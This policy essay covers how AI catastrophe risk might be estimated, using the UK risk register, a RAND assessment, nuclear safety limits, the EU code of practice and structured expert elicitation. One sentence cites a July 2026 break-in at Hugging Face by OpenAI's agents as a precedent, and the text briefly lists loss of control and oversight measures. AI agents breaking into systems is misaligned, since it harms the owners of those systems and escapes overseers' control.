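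The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave five-year estimates for the 24 risks. All the estimates were between 5% and 21.5%, with or without mitigations, so every risk would score 4 for likelihood. Placing the risks on the register's matrix would show that the experts think all of them are serious, but not which to tackle first.

The impact scores would also need adjusting, because the study's thresholds are global and the register is mainly about Britain. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss both count as catastrophes in the study. If the deaths were spread evenly over the world's population, roughly 8,000 would be in Britain, well into the register's top level. Britain's share of the loss, based on the size of its economy, would be a few billion dollars, which is one level lower.

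### Why AI has no square on the matrix

None of this has come up in practice, because the register doesn't score AI as a risk of its own. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) separates acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which cause harm over many years. It lists AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Owners of acute risks must show how AI makes those risks worse; the guide's example is cyberattacks that AI makes faster and easier to launch.

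The UK government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Its method section says that traditional probabilistic assessment works less well for systemic, long-lasting risks, so officials used scenarios and workshops instead. The entry on AI covers biased decisions, disinformation, job losses, cyberattacks and the possible design of bioweapons. It gives no likelihood for any of them and doesn't mention human extinction or people losing control of AI.

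This division makes sense for lost jobs but fits catastrophes less well. A slow transfer of power to machines would be chronic, but an engineered epidemic would be acute. An official who wants to include a forecast should probably propose a narrow acute scenario, such as AI agents disabling hospital computers across a region within two years. She could cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a precedent, whereas she would have no precedent for extinction.

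### An American assessment without a number

Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) quotes the law's definitions. An existential risk is the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction", while global catastrophic risk covers events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. The AI Impacts survey asks about extinction and permanent disempowerment together. Disempowerment falls outside the law's definition of existential risk, but it is probably a global catastrophic risk. The survey's figure therefore wouldn't have shown how much of the risk was existential in the law's sense, even if the question had used a 30-year deadline.

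The Department of Homeland Security gave the assessment to RAND. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered AI along with asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It put the yearly chance of a supervolcanic eruption at 0.0067%, or about 0.2% over 30 years. It reported published estimates for nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%, but gave no figure for AI and described the likelihood as "deeply uncertain".

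They had two reasons for not making probabilities central. The evidence for some risks is so thin that they would have little confidence in any estimate, and they expected that even careful questioning of experts would probably be inadequate for a very new risk. They also thought that ranking such different dangers by probability would hide more than it revealed. For example, a supervolcano estimate rests on geology, and a reader who saw it next to a guess about AI might assume that both had the same kind of basis.

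So they described how each disaster could unfold and where someone could intervene. For AI, they listed options such as human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to roll back a system that goes wrong, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. This gives an official more to act on than a median estimate does. But she can't use it to decide how much to spend on AI rather than on pandemics, and without a probability she will have to assume one, probably without writing it down. Willis and colleagues do warn against mistaking low confidence in an estimate for a low probability, which would be easy to do.

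### Limits that come with a number

Nuclear regulators set numerical limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive explained the approach in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised in 1992). For a member of the public, it treated a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year as intolerable whatever the benefits, and a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator has to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

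The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) add a target for large accidents. The chance that accidents at a site kill 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million.

Estimates of AI catastrophe are well above the upper figure. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, a thousand times that figure, and the outcome would be far worse than 100 deaths. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a lower median estimate, 0.38% by 2100, but even that is about five times the upper figure when converted to an annual risk.

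The comparison isn't quite fair, because the nuclear target applies to one site and the AI estimates cover all AI worldwide. If the superforecasters' estimate were divided equally among five developers, each developer's share would be roughly the upper figure. The larger difference is that a nuclear operator calculates its estimate from the failure rates of individual parts. If a cooling pump fails once in a hundred years and both backups then fail once in a thousand such cases, the reactor loses cooling about once in 100,000 years. An inspector can check that estimate by asking for the pump's maintenance records, or whether one flood could knock out all three pumps together, but she can't check a researcher's 10% this way.

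*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying this kind of analysis to AI. It argues that current methods rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions, and often make no serious attempt to cover the ways AI could harm society. A regulator could learn a good deal from such an analysis even if she didn't believe the total risk estimate, because she could see which steps the developer had guessed.

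The European Union took a looser approach in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four systemic risks from their most capable models: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but can express their estimates as a number, a position on a matrix or a word such as "moderate". They also define their own risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and explain why the risk at each tier is acceptable.

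The code therefore has room for expert judgment, and lists expert panels among the sources a company can use. A survey about "future AI advances" still wouldn't help a company decide which tier its new model belongs in. Conditional forecasts might, such as the biosecurity panel's estimates of how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI let novices make influenza virus. The code's weakness is that a company sets the risk limit it measures itself against, whereas a nuclear operator measures itself against a limit someone else sets.

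### How regulators question experts

When regulators need a probability but lack the data, they sometimes use structured expert elicitation, a procedure for training, questioning and sometimes scoring a small panel of experts. American and European nuclear authorities used it in the 1990s to study the consequences of reactor accidents, and the European Food Safety Authority published guidance on it in 2014.

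The organisers first define a quantity that someone could in principle measure. They choose perhaps a dozen experts, and try to include each serious school of thought rather than a representative sample of the field. They give the experts the same evidence, explain common errors such as overconfidence, and let them practise. Each expert then gives a best estimate and a range, and explains the reasoning behind them. The organisers record all of this so that an outsider can follow how they got from the answers to the result.

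Roger Cooke, a mathematician, added a test of the experts, which he described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Along with the real questions, the experts answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each one, an expert gives the values that she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The truth should fall outside her 5–95% range on about one question in ten. If it does so on four out of ten questions, she is very probably overconfident, since an expert with accurate ranges would miss that often only about 1% of the time.

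An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scored how narrow the ranges were. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration falls below a cut-off. Here is an example with two invented experts.

| | Calibration score | Information score | Weight | Her estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.40 | 1.0 | 91% | 1% |
| Expert B | 0.02 | 2.0 | 9% | 20% |

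A simple average would give 10.5%, while Cooke's weights give 2.7%. A cut-off of 0.05 would exclude Expert B and leave an estimate of 1%. The choice of calibration questions can therefore change the estimate tenfold.

Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 earlier panels by setting the weights with some of the calibration questions and checking the forecasts on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weights in most of them, but those panels mostly dealt with subjects where the calibration questions resembled the real ones. For AI, the organisers could ask about next year's cybercrime losses or test results, and the weights would reflect how well each expert understands the near future of AI. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk. Cooke's method is a sensible choice for a five-year question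 about cyberattacks, but for extinction it would probably make guesses look better supported than they are.

Granger Morgan, an engineer who spent decades running expert elicitations, reviewed their use in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). He thought they were valuable when a decision can't wait for more research, and he preferred numbers to words such as "likely". He mainly criticised organisers who treat elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. Developing good questions can take months, and a poor elicitation can mislead the people it is meant to help.

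Two of Morgan's other warnings apply directly to AI. The first is that some subjects have many experts but none whose knowledge supports a useful prediction. The second is that when experts disagree because they have different theories of how something works, averaging their answers may produce a number that fits none of the theories. He preferred to run the policy analysis separately with each expert's answer and see whether the decision changes. The US Environmental Protection Agency did something like this in 2006 with twelve experts on deaths from fine particles in the air, and reported the benefits of a tighter standard under each expert's judgment.

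A minister can stop worrying about the average if an AI rule looks worthwhile under eleven of twelve judgments. If it looks worthwhile under six, her decision depends on which theory of AI is right, and she can ask what the two sides disagree about.

Elicitation also seems more promising for the parts of a risk than for the whole. Nobody has the experience to say how likely extinction is, but some people have a good idea of how often safety tests miss a dangerous ability, or how long a company would take to notice that someone had stolen a model. Analysts could use those estimates in the kind of step-by-step analysis that nuclear operators do.

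### Who should run it

Even an estimate made with the best method may be useless if the people who need it don't trust its source. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) argues that scientific advice tends to influence decisions when those involved find it salient, credible and legitimate. Advice is salient if it bears on a choice somebody faces, credible if it meets scientific standards, and legitimate if the process behind it treats people with different interests and values fairly. The paper also observes that improving one of these qualities often damages another.

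| Organiser | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group with links to campaigners | Good for raising an issue, poor for a particular bill | Can be high if the methods and data are public | Weak among opponents |
| An independent panel | Depends on whether officials help choose the questions | Strongest, especially if it scores its forecasters | Good if sceptics take part and the funders are acceptable |
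| A government-commissioned panel | Strongest | Depends on whether officials can change the findings | Has a public mandate, but the government has its own interests |

AI Impacts is a research group, but critics have suspected it of activism, and that suspicion does some of the damage that actual campaigning would. Its checks for bias are better than those of many surveys, but they haven't ended the suspicion because they address credibility rather than legitimacy. To improve legitimacy, the organisers could invite a known critic to help write the questions and comment on the results before publication.

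Sarma and colleagues say forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which rules out the AI companies as hosts. The work still needs funding, and other funders may have an interest in AI too. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the MIT study and reviewed its design, though the study says the bank did not influence the data or their interpretation. A bank is a big user of AI and might suffer from AI-enabled fraud. A legislator who disliked the results would probably bring this up, though it is not evidence of bias.

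The choice of experts raises the same problem. Professional Security's *What experts say about risks* observes that the World Economic Forum's survey-based risk report mainly reflects how the private sector sees risks, while the British register draws on departments, intelligence agencies, academics and industry. It is reasonable to consult either group, but each would notice different things about AI.

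A government can commission exactly the forecast it needs, by the date it needs it, but it may also have a stake in the answer. The AI entry in Britain's *Chronic Risks Analysis* cites the government's plan to gain from AI's economic opportunities, and ministers who have promised growth from AI may not welcome a high estimate of the danger. The bias could run the other way if the work is done by a security department that gets more money when threats look worse. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the British risk assessment, stressed transparent assumptions and openness to challenge from different perspectives. Either practice would make both biases easier to spot.

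Splitting the work between the department and an independent body, such as a national academy, would avoid some of these trade-offs. The department would state the decision, the options and the deadline. The independent body would choose the experts, run the elicitation and publish the answers without asking ministers for approval. Developers, civil society groups and sceptics could comment on the draft questions but not on who sits on the panel. The European Food Safety Authority's guidance separates the roles similarly, with one group to frame the problem, another to choose the experts and the method, and a third to question the experts.

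All these safeguards take time, and AI changes quickly. The 2024 survey was 21 months old when AI Impacts published it, and Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments could be too slow if AI advances as fast as some forecasters expect. A standing panel would help, because the organisers would choose and train the experts once and could then put a new question to them within weeks. But the same few people would contribute to every estimate, so a mistake in choosing them would affect all the panel's estimates.
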